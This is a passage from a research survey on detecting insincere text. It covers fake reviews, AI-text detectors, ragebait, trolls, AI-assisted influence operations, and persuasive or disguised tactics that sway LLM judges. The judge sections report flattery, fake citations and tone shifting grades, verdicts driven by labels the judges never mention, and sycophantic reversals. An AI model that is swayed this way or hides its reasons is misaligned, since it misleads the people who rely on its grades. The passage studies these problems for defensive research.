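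The models relied more on length. They were more accurate on longer genuine reviews (a correlation of 0.85) and less accurate on longer fakes (−0.47), as would be expected if they treated length and detail as signs of a real customer. The fakes averaged 66 words and the genuine reviews 36, although a few very long fakes raised the average. Reliance on length could therefore partly explain why the models flagged genuine reviews more often. A forger could easily exploit it by asking a chatbot for a longer review.

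### Detectors trained on machine-written text

Fine-tuned detectors do much better than these prompted models, as long as the text resembles their training data. In *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*, Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026) collected human-written Amazon reviews, news articles, scientific abstracts and answers to questions. They had seven language models write a counterpart to each text using six kinds of prompt. They then fine-tuned each detector on one combination of model, prompt and text type, and changed one of these at a time.

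Accuracy was nearly perfect under familiar conditions and dropped substantially under unfamiliar ones. Some of the drops coincided with changes in features such as verb tense and pronouns, but no single feature explained them all. Each review was at least 350 characters long, roughly twice the average in Meng and colleagues' sample, which probably made the task easier than it would be on Amazon.

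It can be hard to predict which models' text a detector will miss. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) tested two detectors on general text from models that neither had seen in training. One caught most text from DeepSeek and Gemini but failed on GPT-5.2. The other did well on GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek but missed much of the text from Gemini.

Language models can also have trouble recognizing their own writing. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) reports that the open-weight model Mistral 7B couldn't reliably detect its own output. This might help explain why o1 caught only one of its own reviews in 75 attempts, but it doesn't explain why Grok-3, which didn't write those reviews, caught none of them.

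Detectors do worse on unfamiliar text, but better training reduces the loss. *Detecting the Machine* found that every type of detector lost between 5 and 30 points of AUC (on a scale of 0 to 100) on an unfamiliar collection, though the best still scored 97. *A General Method for Detecting Information Generated by Large Language Models* (2025) describes a detector designed to ignore features specific to particular models and topics. When both the model and the type of text were new, its average AUC was 89, compared with 84 for the best existing method and 56 for the worst. The detector also beat three older methods at spotting restaurant and business reviews that Gemini 2.0 Pro had written in the style of Yelp.

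A review site can't know which model the next forger will use, so results on unfamiliar models are the ones that matter to it.

### What platforms use besides the text

Large platforms also examine who posted a review, when, and from where. *JARVIS* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the Chinese retailer JD.com uses. For each suspicious review, software finds the 25 most similar reviews from the past 30 days, comparing both text and images. It adds the accounts, devices, internet addresses and products connected to these reviews, along with other reviews that the same accounts or devices posted around the same time. A language model then uses this evidence to classify the review as deceptive or not. The system acts automatically on high-risk cases and sends less certain ones to human moderators.

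On JD.com's own data, the system had a precision of 98.8% and caught 90.1% of the deceptive reviews. The company's previous system, which also combined text with other evidence, had a precision of 95.3% and caught 83.0%. A method developed to spot AI-written restaurant reviews caught only 64.8%, even after training on the same data. Removing the accounts, devices and other connections lowered the new system's performance more than removing the similar reviews did.

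These figures are far better than anything prompted models have achieved from the text alone, but Lu and colleagues don't explain how JD.com decided which reviews were deceptive. If its moderators relied on shared devices and accounts, a system given the same evidence would be expected to match their labels. The method also works best against people who post many fakes, since an employee who posts one complaint from a new account at home leaves few connections to find.

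Timing can also help. *TH-GNN* (Swarup, Shrivastava and Thakur, 2026) studies fake accounts that AI agents create to push products up or down in a recommendation system. Its detector combines review text with links between accounts and the time gaps between events, which can show bursts of activity. On one type of attack, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 10.9 points higher than that of the best text-only detector.

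Trustpilot, a business review website, also looks for unusual or coordinated activity. It reports removing about 6% of reviews as fake, most of them found by its automated systems. Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026), in *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, looked for signs of AI-written fakes among the remaining reviews, without trying to classify individual reviews. They expected forgers to become more active whenever language models became better or cheaper. Using 13.8 million reviews from 2023 and 2024, they compared the weeks before and after ten dates on which OpenAI released models or cut prices. Their comparison group was reviews that Trustpilot had linked to a confirmed purchase or experience, which are harder to fake.

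After these dates, the share of one-star reviews rose by 0.34 percentage points among unverified reviews relative to verified ones, and the share of five-star reviews fell by 0.46 points. New models contributed more to the change than lower prices did. The researchers found no significant change in the reviews' length or similarity to each other, so neither measure revealed the change.

Lerman and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that businesses used the new models to attack competitors. They acknowledge that Trustpilot's filters may remove fake praise more effectively than fake complaints, which would hide any rise in self-promotion. Honest complaints could also explain the pattern. Unverified reviews were already about one star lower on average, perhaps because unhappy customers prefer to stay anonymous, and a better chatbot would make it easier for those customers to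 write a review.

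## Feigned outrage, irony and false identities in online posts

No record can confirm that the author of an angry political post is really angry, in the way that a purchase record can confirm that a reviewer bought a product. The author's name, country and employer may be false too. Researchers have mostly worked around this by studying what readers can see in a post, such as sarcasm or an apparent wish to provoke.

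### Irony

If the customer with the two broken kettles had written, "Great company, only two cracked lids so far," the praise would be as insincere as the rival employee's fury, but the customer would want readers to notice. Irony fails if nobody recognizes it, so ironic writers usually leave clues, while people performing sincerity try not to.

The main clue is a mismatch between the words and the situation. Inoshita and Mizuno (2025), in *World model inspired sarcasm reasoning with large language model agents*, built a detector that measures it. One copy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini rates how positive the words are, from −1 to 1. Two more copies imagine a likely situation and rate how people would normally feel about it. The detector then calculates

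D = M − E,

where M is the rating of the words and E is the rating of the normal feeling. Another copy rates how well the post fits a sarcastic intention, and a logistic regression combines the results.

With invented ratings, the ironic praise might get an M of 0.8 and, because cracked lids annoy people, an E of −0.8, so D would be 1.6. The furious complaint might get −0.8 for both, so D would be zero whether a customer or the rival's employee wrote it. People who feign a feeling usually pick one that fits the situation, so there is no mismatch. Inoshita and Mizuno note that exaggeration, humor or deception can also produce a large mismatch. The measure might therefore flag a faker who overdoes the fury, along with sincere people who overreact.

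On three collections of political debate posts and tweets, this detector averaged 75.0% accuracy, compared with 73.1% for GPT-4.1 mini given a plain question. In *RAM-SD*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o on the same collections plus dialogue from television shows. It averaged 68.7%, but 59.4% when prompted to reason step by step. Their system, which also looks up similar posts with known labels, reached 77.7%.

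A model's score for recognizing sarcasm depends heavily on the test. In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (2026), Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash recognized all of the posts in a set with hard-to-spot sarcasm and OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini recognized 99%, while GPT-4o mini recognized about 26% and GPT-5 Nano 5%. In *CFMS* (2026), which tests sarcasm in combinations of text and images, the same Gemini model was right 77% of the time in one of the two languages tested, Chinese and English, and 72% in the other. These tests don't include the leading models of late 2026.

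Bias also affects sarcasm detection. In *Focus on What You Need* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4V caught 96.5% of the sarcastic posts. But its accuracy was only 71.0% and its precision 59.4%, which implies that it also labeled about 47% of the non-sarcastic posts as sarcastic.

Sarcasm is hard to recognize in text partly because people often signal it by tone of voice. In *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models on Spoken Sarcasm Detection*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) gave Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni transcripts of English sitcom dialogue, then added the sound. With sound, the model recognized 23 sarcastic lines it had missed, but it also raised 11 new false alarms and missed two sarcastic lines it had caught before. On Chinese stand-up comedy, adding sound recovered 34 sarcastic lines but caused 43 new false alarms and corrected no earlier ones, so there it mainly made the model more likely to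 answer "sarcastic."

Ironic writers have to signal their irony in the words, and they may aim the signal at particular readers. *The Register Gap* (2026), on public debate in Nigeria, points out that switching from Standard English into Pidgin can itself signal sarcasm. A model that doesn't know the convention may take the remark literally. Someone performing sincerity doesn't want any readers to notice, and so has no reason to include such a signal.

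A model can be excellent at detecting irony and still perform at chance on feigned beliefs, as the models tested on DeFaBel did. Recognizing irony does help a model avoid mislabeling ironic statements as lies.

### Ragebait on Japanese X

Ragebait is content designed to make people angry so that they will react to it. Its author may feign outrage, but may also be truly angry, or calm and not pretending otherwise.

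Qi, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Characterization*, built a ragebait detector for Japanese posts on X. They began with a 1% sample of activity from October 2022 to June 2023 and kept 5.8 million posts that had attracted some attention. They randomly selected 20,000 of these and prompted GPT-5.4 mini to consider whether each post appeared intended to anger, upset or provoke readers, and whether it was likely to do so. The model labeled 822 posts, or 4.1%, as ragebait.

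The 822 posts were too few to train a good classifier, so Qi and colleagues used them and an equal number of others to train a rough one. It picked out 30,000 more posts that looked like ragebait and had high engagement. GPT-5.4 mini labeled these too, classifying 8,747 as ragebait. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 9,279 ragebait posts, which they matched with the same number of other posts.

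Two crowd workers judged 200 of the posts without seeing GPT-5.4 mini's labels. They agreed with the model on 75.0% and 74.5% of the posts, almost as often as they agreed with each other (78.5%).

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned six Japanese language models on the labeled posts and combined the best three by vote. On 2,000 test posts, the combination was 84% accurate, catching 86% of the ragebait and wrongly flagging 18% of the other posts. However, these figures measure agreement with GPT-5.4 mini's labels. If the classifiers and the crowd workers differed from those labels independently, they would agree with each other only about 67% of the time.

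The researchers then applied the classifiers to 17.4 million posts and flagged 1.1 million, or 6.4%. An 18% false-positive rate would have produced far more flags. The test set was harder than ordinary traffic because about half of its non-ragebait posts came from those the rough classifier had marked as suspicious.

Many of the 1.1 million flags may still be wrong, even by GPT-5.4 mini's standard. If 4.1% of the 17.4 million posts were ragebait, as in the random sample, and the classifiers caught 86% of them, only about 55% of the flagged posts would be ragebait. This estimate is rough because the researchers filtered the two sets of posts differently.

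Party politics, moral condemnation of other people, vaccines and disease, and gender and discrimination made up 52% of the flagged posts' content and 15% of other posts' content. The flagged posts received likes at about the usual rate but replies and quotes faster. An emotion classifier found anger in 27% of the replies to flagged posts and 4% of the replies to others.

Qi and colleagues take these reactions as further evidence that their detector finds intentionally provocative posts. The reactions support the half of the definition about readers, but they are weaker evidence about authors' intent, because a sincere post about vaccines or discrimination can also make people angry.

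GPT-5.4 mini and both crowd workers labeled as ragebait a post about people who still believe government announcements. The author claims to have stopped getting angry at them and to have concluded that "fools remain fools for life." The author may be insulting these people to get attention, or may sincerely believe what the post says. The author may also be lying about no longer being angry. The label doesn't show which of these is true, because it reflects only how the post looked to a model and two readers who didn't know the author's state of mind.

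### "Insincere" questions and troll posts

Older research on "insincere questions" has the same weakness. In *Detecting Insincere Questions from Text*, Rachha and Vanmane (2020) trained BERT and three related models on 1.3 million Quora questions, about 80,000 of them labeled "insincere." They define an insincere question by its author's purpose, which is to make a statement rather than get an answer, but the four signs they list are features of the text: a non-neutral tone, disparaging or inflammatory content, no basis in reality, and explicit content.

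These signs can be misleading. Someone who believes an insulting stereotype and sincerely wants to know the reason for it would look insincere. The kettle maker's employee could ask, "Has anyone else had trouble with this company's lids?" and show none of the four signs.

Research on trolls has an even wider gap between the definition and the labels. *TrollHunter [Evader]* (Jachim, Sharevski and Treebridge, 2020) describes a troll as someone who pretends to sincerely want to belong to a group but really wants to disrupt it, which is very close to performed sincerity. To build the dataset, two researchers read 25,000 tweets about COVID-19 and labeled them by hashtag, topic, sentiment and user behavior. They counted some topics as suspicious, such as the rumor linking 5G phone networks to the virus, along with strongly negative sentiment.

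The two researchers agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.83 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). But they could have applied the same criteria consistently and both been wrong about an author's motives. Jachim and colleagues acknowledge that they may have misread intentions, and they did not try to separate state-sponsored trolls from true believers. A frightened person who sincerely passed on the 5G rumor could therefore be labeled a troll.

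The next table compares the best classifiers for the three kinds of label. The error rates and d′ follow from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

| Label | Share of test posts with the label | Accuracy | Accuracy of never flagging | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ragebait | 50% | 84% | 50% | 18% | 14% | 2.0 |
| Insincere question | 6% | 97% | 94% | 1.5% | 27% | 2.8 |
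| Trolling tweet | 3% | 98.5% | 97% | 0.7% | 30% | 3.0 |

The two highest accuracies are only a few points above what a classifier would score by never flagging anything. Even so, a d′ of 2 to 3 is about ten times the 0.23 that people average when they judge lies. For ragebait and troll posts, the labelers relied largely on the text, so a classifier can find most of what they used there. The signs of an "insincere" question are likewise all visible to a reader. The higher d′ therefore doesn't mean that insincerity is easier to see in a tweet or a question than in a lie. These classifiers are good at recognizing posts that look insincere, but nobody can calculate from such data how often their authors were insincere.

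Other researchers start from accounts that investigators have traced to a troll farm, an organization that pays people to post under false identities. If the tracing is correct, it provides much better ground truth about identity than a reader's impression does. The best-known troll farm is Russia's Internet Research Agency. Jachim and colleagues mention a detector that analyzed the emotion, moral language and sentiment of the agency's accounts and reached an F1 score of 0.94.

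It still doesn't show whether a particular post is insincere. A paid troll may agree with some of what they post. According to another study that Jachim and colleagues describe, the agency's accounts posted little original material and mostly retweeted other people. When such an account retweets a real American's genuine anger, a dataset labeled by account would count the retweet as a troll's post and the original as an ordinary one. A detector that reads only the text could not classify both correctly, because their text is identical.

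Such a detector may also learn to recognize a campaign's politics instead of its dishonesty. Around the 2016 US election, the Russian accounts supported Donald Trump and Iranian ones opposed him, and neither group behaved consistently over time.

### Cases that other evidence exposed

In some cases the posters' identities came out later, which shows who was fooled. In April 2025, the moderators of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, announced that University of Zurich researchers had secretly posted AI-written comments there for months. The accounts had posed as a rape survivor and a trauma counselor, among others. Forum users argued with them and sometimes credited them with changing their minds. The moderators learned of the deception when the researchers told them about it afterwards.

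In January 2026, someone claiming to work for a food delivery company wrote an indignant Reddit post about how the company exploited its drivers. The post convinced a large audience, and tens of thousands of users upvoted it. As proof, the author sent the journalist Casey Newton a photo of an employee badge. The photo exposed the author because it contained the invisible watermark that Google adds to images from its AI models.

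A campaign against American data centers comes closer to feigned public anger. OpenAI's *"Data Center Bandwagon" Campaign* (2026) describes ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, whose users posed as Americans from various backgrounds and generated posts criticizing the centers. Real Americans make the same criticisms, so a post could match a sincere one word for word. OpenAI could see that the users had written their prompts in Chinese, but readers of the posts could not. CyberScoop reports that the users also hid their locations with VPNs and were traced to a Chinese technology company with government contracts.

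Language sometimes reveals a false identity. In August 2026, OpenAI described a Russian operation that included a Telegram channel called "American Observer." One text on the channel promised "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy," which an American would be unlikely to write. But odd English only suggests that the writer is foreign, and most foreign writers are honest. Writers who do want to deceive can also have a chatbot correct the errors in seconds.

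The same operation promoted the International Burke Institute, a website that claimed to be a community of experts based in Israel. It listed at least three current and former experts from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, from the Council, reports that none of them had heard of the institute. Much of the institute's research was apparently copied from other scholars and credited to the wrong people, so it could read like real scholarship.

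The most elaborate false front is Dark Clark, a Russian operation in Latin America that OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* made public in October 2026. Its operators set up a Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in the region. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the local researchers they hired apparently did not know they were working for Russians. Lautman (2026) writes in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* that the operators used the invented name Mia Clark to direct the staff and pay their salaries. OpenAI identified more than 60 articles from the center, many with original research.

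A judge who called one of these articles honest may well have been right about its author, since the researchers did their work in good faith. The deception was about who had ordered the article and why. Its author didn't know either, so even a skilled interviewer couldn't have got the truth from them.

The operators also posed as education officials in Lima and emailed schools instructions to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom Moscow uses to portray Ukraine as a Nazi state. By the operators' own account, some schools complied and sent back photographs. Articles accusing Ukraine of spreading extremism then appeared in Peruvian and Polish media, and a Polish member of the European Parliament responded to one. The operators also used ChatGPT to forge supposedly leaked documents, and some of their false claims spread widely enough to draw official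 denials.

The deception fooled the employees, several news outlets and apparently some of the schools. OpenAI had an advantage over all of them because the operators had described the campaigns to ChatGPT. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) explains that they seem to have used it mostly to write reports for their superiors. Lautman notes that some of these reports exaggerated the operators' successes or claimed credit for events they had nothing to do with, so OpenAI had to check the claims against what had appeared in the media.

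OpenAI exposed an Iranian operation in the same report. The accounts mostly used Persian prompts and appeared to originate in Iran. The operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran in about a dozen publications, one of which had almost two million Facebook followers. The publications' editors, who assess writers for a living, failed to notice that the journalists were fake. Antoniuk reports that the operators also generated batches of social media comments, which attracted few likes or replies and so seem to have been less successful than the articles.

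Researchers can't calculate an error rate for readers or models from these cases alone. They would also need a comparable set of sincere posts and a record of how readers or models judged both sets. The cases are also unlikely to be typical, because OpenAI can find only operators who use its products, and careful ones may go undetected. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer leaves OpenAI no prompts to inspect.

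### No direct test of feigned outrage

No published experiment seems to have tested whether language models can tell feigned outrage from real outrage. Such an experiment would need to measure authors' feelings before they wrote. Researchers could adapt the design of DeFaBel. Each participant would rate how angry various issues made them, then write one post about an issue that infuriated them and another about one they didn't care about, with a bonus for sounding furious in both. Because different issues would anger different participants, a model couldn't succeed just by recognizing the topic. The ratings would be imperfect, since people can become angry while writing.

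The nearest existing evidence on feigned feelings comes from the descriptions of people whom the speaker liked or disliked, where prompted models performed close to chance. On disguised framing, the closest research is on humblebragging, or boasts disguised as complaints. The example in the title of *My life is miserable, have to sign 500 autographs everyday* (2024) is easier to recognize than a well-disguised boast would be, because only a celebrity has that problem. The study also relied partly on synthetic examples, and the paper acknowledges that people often can't agree on what counts as a humblebrag.

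None of the studies of online posts described here tested false-flag denials either, although such a test should be easier to run because an employer can confirm who works for it. Researchers could ask employees and outsiders to post about a company and deny any connection to it. The closest test is the interviews about cheating, in which Gemini classified most of the innocent people as lying, along with the guilty.

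A denial on its own may contain no sign of whether it is honest. The officials who denied the stories based on Dark Clark's forged documents were presumably telling the truth, but an official embarrassed by a genuine leak could issue the same statement.

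## Persuasive language aimed at a model that grades

Researchers who study online posts rarely know whether an author was sincere. Tests of LLM judges avoid this problem because the researchers write the insincere part themselves. For example, they add flattery or a false claim of expert approval to an answer, then compare its grades with and without the addition. A judge can recognize such a tactic without resisting it, and vice versa.

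### Seven appeals added to wrong solutions

Mathematics suits this design because a plea to the grader doesn't change whether a solution is correct. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models as judges, four from OpenAI and ten open-weight models from Alibaba and Meta. They took up to 100 questions from each of five benchmarks and 40 from a sixth. The questions ranged from elementary arithmetic to college-level statistics. GPT-4o wrote a solution to each question with a deliberate error in calculation, logic or notation, and people checked that the reasoning was easy to trace. The judges scored each solution from 0 to 5 for correctness.

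The researchers then added one of seven kinds of appeal, each in five wordings. GPT-4o had written the solutions on request, so the hard work and expert approval mentioned in the appeals were invented.

The table covers four of the judges (Qwen 2.5 14B, Qwen 2.5 72B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o) on six benchmarks, or 24 cases for each appeal. The last column, calculated from the published scores, includes cases where the score fell.

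| Appeal | Content | Cases with a higher score | Average rise in those cases | Average change in all 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Reminder of the judge's supposed earlier verdicts | 22 | 3.55% | +3.2% |
| Reciprocity | Request to reward the author's effort | 23 | 2.34% | +2.2% |
| Identity | Claim that the judge's own values favor the solution | 20 | 2.33% | +1.8% |
| Authority | Claim of an expert's approval | 18 | 2.49% | +1.5% |
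| Flattery | Praise for the judge's expertise | 16 | 1.21% | +0.4% |
| Majority | Claim that most people agree | 11 | 1.41% | −0.7% |
| Pity | Plea about difficult circumstances | 7 | 0.89% | −1.0% |

Hwang and colleagues averaged score changes only over the cases where the score rose, so every appeal in their ranking seems to help. Averaged over all 24 cases, claims of majority support and pleas for pity lowered the score. An appeal with no effect would raise the score about half the time by chance, so the 16 successes reported for flattery (17 according to the published scores) are weak evidence that it works. The results for consistency and reciprocity are much too regular to be chance.

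Appeals to pity were the least effective. They lowered the scores Qwen 2.5 72B gave on all six benchmarks, by 0.6% to 3.0%. The wording may be partly responsible, because the pleas conceded that the solution might have limitations, which could reasonably lead a judge to look for errors.

The largest shift in the table's data came from GPT-3.5 Turbo on the 40 competition problems. An appeal to consistency raised its average score for the wrong solutions from 3.88 to 4.19. That increase of 0.31 points, or 8.0%, is about what would result if 12 of the 40 solutions each gained a full point. A typical successful appeal had a much smaller effect, a rise of 3.55%, which is about an eighth of a point on a score of 3.5.

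The judges' scores without persuasive language are more worrying than most of the score changes it caused. The four judges' averages for wrong solutions ranged from 2.58 to 4.40 out of 5. Some partial credit is fair for a solution with one mistake, but an average of 4.40 is already so high that persuasive language could raise it by at most 0.60.

Hwang and colleagues conclude that every judge was vulnerable and that larger models were not reliably safer. For example, the appeals swayed Llama 3.1 70B more often than the 8B version. Across seven appeals and six benchmarks, scores rose in 40 of 42 cases for Qwen 2.5 14B but in only 14 for GPT-4o, whose scores fell by about 0.7% on average. Even so, someone who knew to use reciprocity would have gained marks from GPT-4o on five of the six benchmarks.

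Combining two appeals raised scores more than using one. With Qwen 2.5 14B as the judge, an appeal to consistency alone raised scores by 1.6% to 3.4%, and adding an appeal to identity brought the increase to 5.8% to 10.6%. A persistent author might raise scores further, since *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026) cites attacks that find which style changes raise a particular judge's scores without changing the text's meaning.

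The main experiment used no correct solutions, so it can't show whether appeals make the judge worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. An appeal that raised the scores of both equally would leave the ranking unchanged. A smaller test with pairs of solutions comes closer to measuring harm. Qwen 2.5 14B preferred solution A in 36% of 100 pairs and solution B in 41%, and called the rest ties. When the researchers added an appeal to consistency to A, it won 42% and B won 40.5%. Nearly all of A's gain came from former ties, so the appeal mostly affected close cases.

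### Open pleading and disguised evidence

These judges all date from 2025 or earlier. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, tested newer ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. Opus reasoned before answering, Haiku did not, and GPT-5.6 was tested both ways. Each judge chose the better of two answers, with instructions to put correctness first, not to reward a confident tone for its own sake, and to ignore any claims about grading inside the answers.

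In one test, Subramanian added a note to the wrong answer in 300 pairs, telling the evaluator that someone had verified the answer. The note reversed only 0.4% of Opus's correct verdicts and 2.3% of Haiku's, but it reversed 77.3% of those from Qwen3.5-4B, a much smaller model. Haiku's accuracy rose from 74.6% to 88.1%, which suggests that it treated the note as evidence against the answer.

Fake citations were far more effective. Subramanian tested them using pairs from CALM, an existing collection for measuring bias in judges, with a book reference or a web address added to the worse answer. The book reference changed 31% of Opus's verdicts and the web address changed 27%. For the other three judges, the figures ranged from 28% to 33%, and reasoning made little difference to GPT-5.6. Random variation can't explain these changes, because making the worse answer longer or more cheerful changed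 only 2% to 3% of Opus's verdicts. A third version added a quotation, but its results are unreliable because it usually changed the substance of the answer as well.

The note and the citation are both meant to get a better grade, but the note is an open request, while the citation is disguised adversarial framing. A genuine citation would be a reason to trust an answer, so a judge that can't look up the book has to either credit a source that may not exist or ignore one that might be real. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of disguise, though, because the two experiments used different pairs and the instructions included a warning about claims of grading but not about invented sources.

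Displays of emotion had an even larger effect, in the opposite direction. When the better answer had an angry tone, 91% of Opus's verdicts changed. A fearful tone changed 71% and a sad one 58%. In a separate set of pairs, when the better answer contained fallacious reasoning, Opus switched away from it 93% of the time, so an angry tone hurt an answer about as much as a real flaw did.

Subramanian interprets this as bias, and two models used to audit the rewrites found that nearly all of them had kept their substance. Some of the changes in the judges' choices may still be reasonable, because a judge comparing two correct answers has to choose on helpfulness, and few people want an angry explanation. Either way, displays of emotion don't always affect language models the same way. When Miah and colleagues asked models to detect lies, the models tended to treat strong emotion as a sign of honesty.

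### Verdicts that move without a mention

A judge model's written reasons might reveal what influenced its verdict. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues tested this in *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), using six judge models, 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of creative texts. They gave the two texts in each pair invented labels, such as a date of 2025 for one and 1950 for the other, then swapped the labels and asked the models to judge the pair again.

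The shift in verdicts is the difference in how often the judge chose the first text under each labeling. The researchers also counted how many of the judge's explanations mentioned the label. On the factual questions, all four combinations of shifting and mentioning occurred.

| Judge and label | Shift in verdicts | Explanations that mention the label |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, date | 30 points | 0% |
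| Qwen3 235B, date | 32 points | 57% |
| Qwen3 235B, author's ethnicity | 3 points | 46% |
| GPT-4o, author's gender | 2 points | 0% |

GPT-4o and Qwen3 favored the supposedly newer answer to almost the same degree, but only Qwen3 gave the date as a reason, so mentioning the date did not reduce its effect. Qwen3 also often mentioned an author's ethnicity, although ethnicity had hardly any overall effect on its choices.

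Across all judges and labels, verdicts shifted by an average of 23 points for creative texts and 18 for factual answers, but explanations mentioned the labels only 2% of the time for creative texts, compared with 10% for factual answers. In creative texts, labeling one author educated and the other uneducated moved Qwen3's verdicts by 74 points, although only 13% of its explanations mentioned education. Judges may rely more on labels when quality is hard to verify. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* describes a related finding that when a judge's instructions were reworded, the stability of its verdicts depended more on whether the judged quality was verifiable than on the size of the model.

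These labels appeared in the judge's prompt rather than in the author's text, so they are not quite rhetoric, and there was some reason for the judge to rely on them. Preferring a 2025 label to a 1950 one is also defensible for a question about science, though less so for a story.

The measures have limits too. The researchers asked judges only for a brief reason, so a judge may have registered a label without mentioning it. The shift is also a net figure, so it would have been zero if ethnicity labels had moved equal numbers of Qwen3's verdicts toward Black authors and toward White authors.

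A judge's explanation can also reflect a tactic without naming it. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, had five small open-weight models compare summaries of the same document. In most of their experiments, the two summaries were paraphrases of each other. The researchers expected judges to reward certainty and call it precision. When they made one summary more assertive without changing its facts, its share of wins rose by 4 to 11 percentage points, depending on the judge. By an automatic measure, 48% to 67% of the explanations used language that matched the assertive tone. Someone who read only such an explanation could easily mistake it for an assessment of the summary's content.

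### Instructions and procedures that might help

The simplest defense is to tell the judge to ignore persuasion. Hwang and colleagues tried this with Qwen 2.5 14B on one benchmark. The instruction partly reduced the effects of some appeals, such as consistency, but not those of reciprocity or identity. A similar instruction seems to have worked for Subramanian's large judges when an open note tried to influence them. The difference could come from newer models, the kind of appeal, or both.

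Asking a model to reason more before grading can strengthen the effect of persuasive language. When Qwen 2.5 14B had to reason step by step, its justification often repeated the persuasive language, and its scores tended to rise further. Tapwal and colleagues saw the same pattern when they told judges to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. Assertive phrasing then moved outcomes by 8 to 14 points instead of 4 to 11. They suggest that the judges gave the tone extra credit under criteria such as fluency.

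Their other procedure, Proof-Before-Preference, nearly removed the effect. It has three steps:

1. The judge writes notes on each summary under the four criteria, quoting the passages that support each note, and gives no verdict.
2. It scores the summaries from these notes alone and can't add evidence or edit the notes.
3. It adds up the scores to reach a verdict, and its explanation may refer only to the notes.

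With this procedure, assertive phrasing changed outcomes by 0 to 2 points, and only 18% to 26% of explanations matched the tone. A judge that must quote its evidence first has less opportunity to choose a winner first and justify it afterwards.

However, part of the improvement may come from judges declaring ties more often. Without any labels or changes of tone, judges using the procedure called 82% to 94% of the equal pairs ties, while judges asked for a direct verdict almost never did. "Tie" was the right answer for these pairs, but a judge that always answers "tie" would also be impossible to sway. Testing pairs that differ in quality would show whether judges using the procedure can still pick the better text. Tapwal and colleagues also tested only summaries and reported no confidence intervals, which matters when the effects are a few points.

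The procedure would probably do little against a fake citation, since the judge could copy the invented book into its notes as evidence. Giving the judge a trusted answer may be more useful. Subramanian also tested decision models, which output probabilities without writing text. One of them, Kev-4B, was 26 points less accurate when the more elaborate answer was wrong than when it was right. The gap disappeared when the model instead checked each final answer against a reference answer. This check works only for questions with a single correct answer.

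### Legal arguments and apparent resistance

In law, a good judge is open to persuasion. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) tested how models respond to competing arguments in 15 hard cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Appellate judges had disagreed about all of them, so none had an uncontroversial right answer. Four models acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 arguments. Each of 20 judge set-ups then read the facts of a case and one argument for each side, written by different advocates, and picked a winner.

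The advocates appeared on either side at random, so a judge that ignored the arguments would let each of them win half the time. The researchers measured persuadability as the distance from that result:

p = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

Here m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of cases that two advocates won against each other, and n is the number of cases they argued. If one advocate wins 75 of 100 cases, p is (75 − 25)/200, or 0.25.

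Every judge could be persuaded to some degree. Across all pairs of advocates, the better one won an average of about 58% to 70% of the time, depending on the judge. In each judge's most lopsided pairing, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, the better advocate won between 63% and just over 90% of the time.

An advocate could win more often by making better legal points or by presenting the same points more attractively. To separate content from rhetorical form, Suttle and Lillis gave some advocates a summary of the arguments that lawyers had made in the real case. If content decides the outcome, the summary should help weak advocates catch up. Average persuadability fell for 14 of the 20 judges, but none of the changes was statistically significant.

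GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 each also argued against a copy of itself, with only one side given the summary. The side with the summary won more often in all eight contests, with win rates between 51% and 68%. Content therefore matters, but the effect was small and was significant in only one individual contest. Style doesn't necessarily explain everything else, because an advocate can also choose better points from the same summary or reason about them more clearly.

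A comparison with human readers was inconclusive. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and agreed on only 100, barely more than chance. Like the model judges, both rated GPT-5.1 highest, but unlike them, neither put GPT-4o last. The model judges may therefore have responded to features that these readers thought unimportant.

The study also shows how a judge can look resistant to persuasion because it can't tell a strong argument from a weak one. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning had the lowest average persuadability of all 20 set-ups. Yet when the researchers reversed the order of the parties and their arguments, its choice of winner changed in 58% of trials, compared with 17% for GPT-5.1 with medium reasoning. When they gave each judge only an argument against its original verdict, GPT-5-nano changed its verdict 82% of the time and GPT-5.1 did so 17% of the time. GPT-5-nano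 had seemed hard to persuade only because two opposing arguments swayed it about equally.

An argument's effect on a model can depend heavily on how it is presented. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its larger reasoning budget, changed its verdict in 11% of trials when the opposing argument appeared in a fresh prompt, and in 55% when the same argument came as a user's reply to its earlier verdict. Suttle and Lillis attribute the difference to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user.

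### Measuring recognition and resistance together

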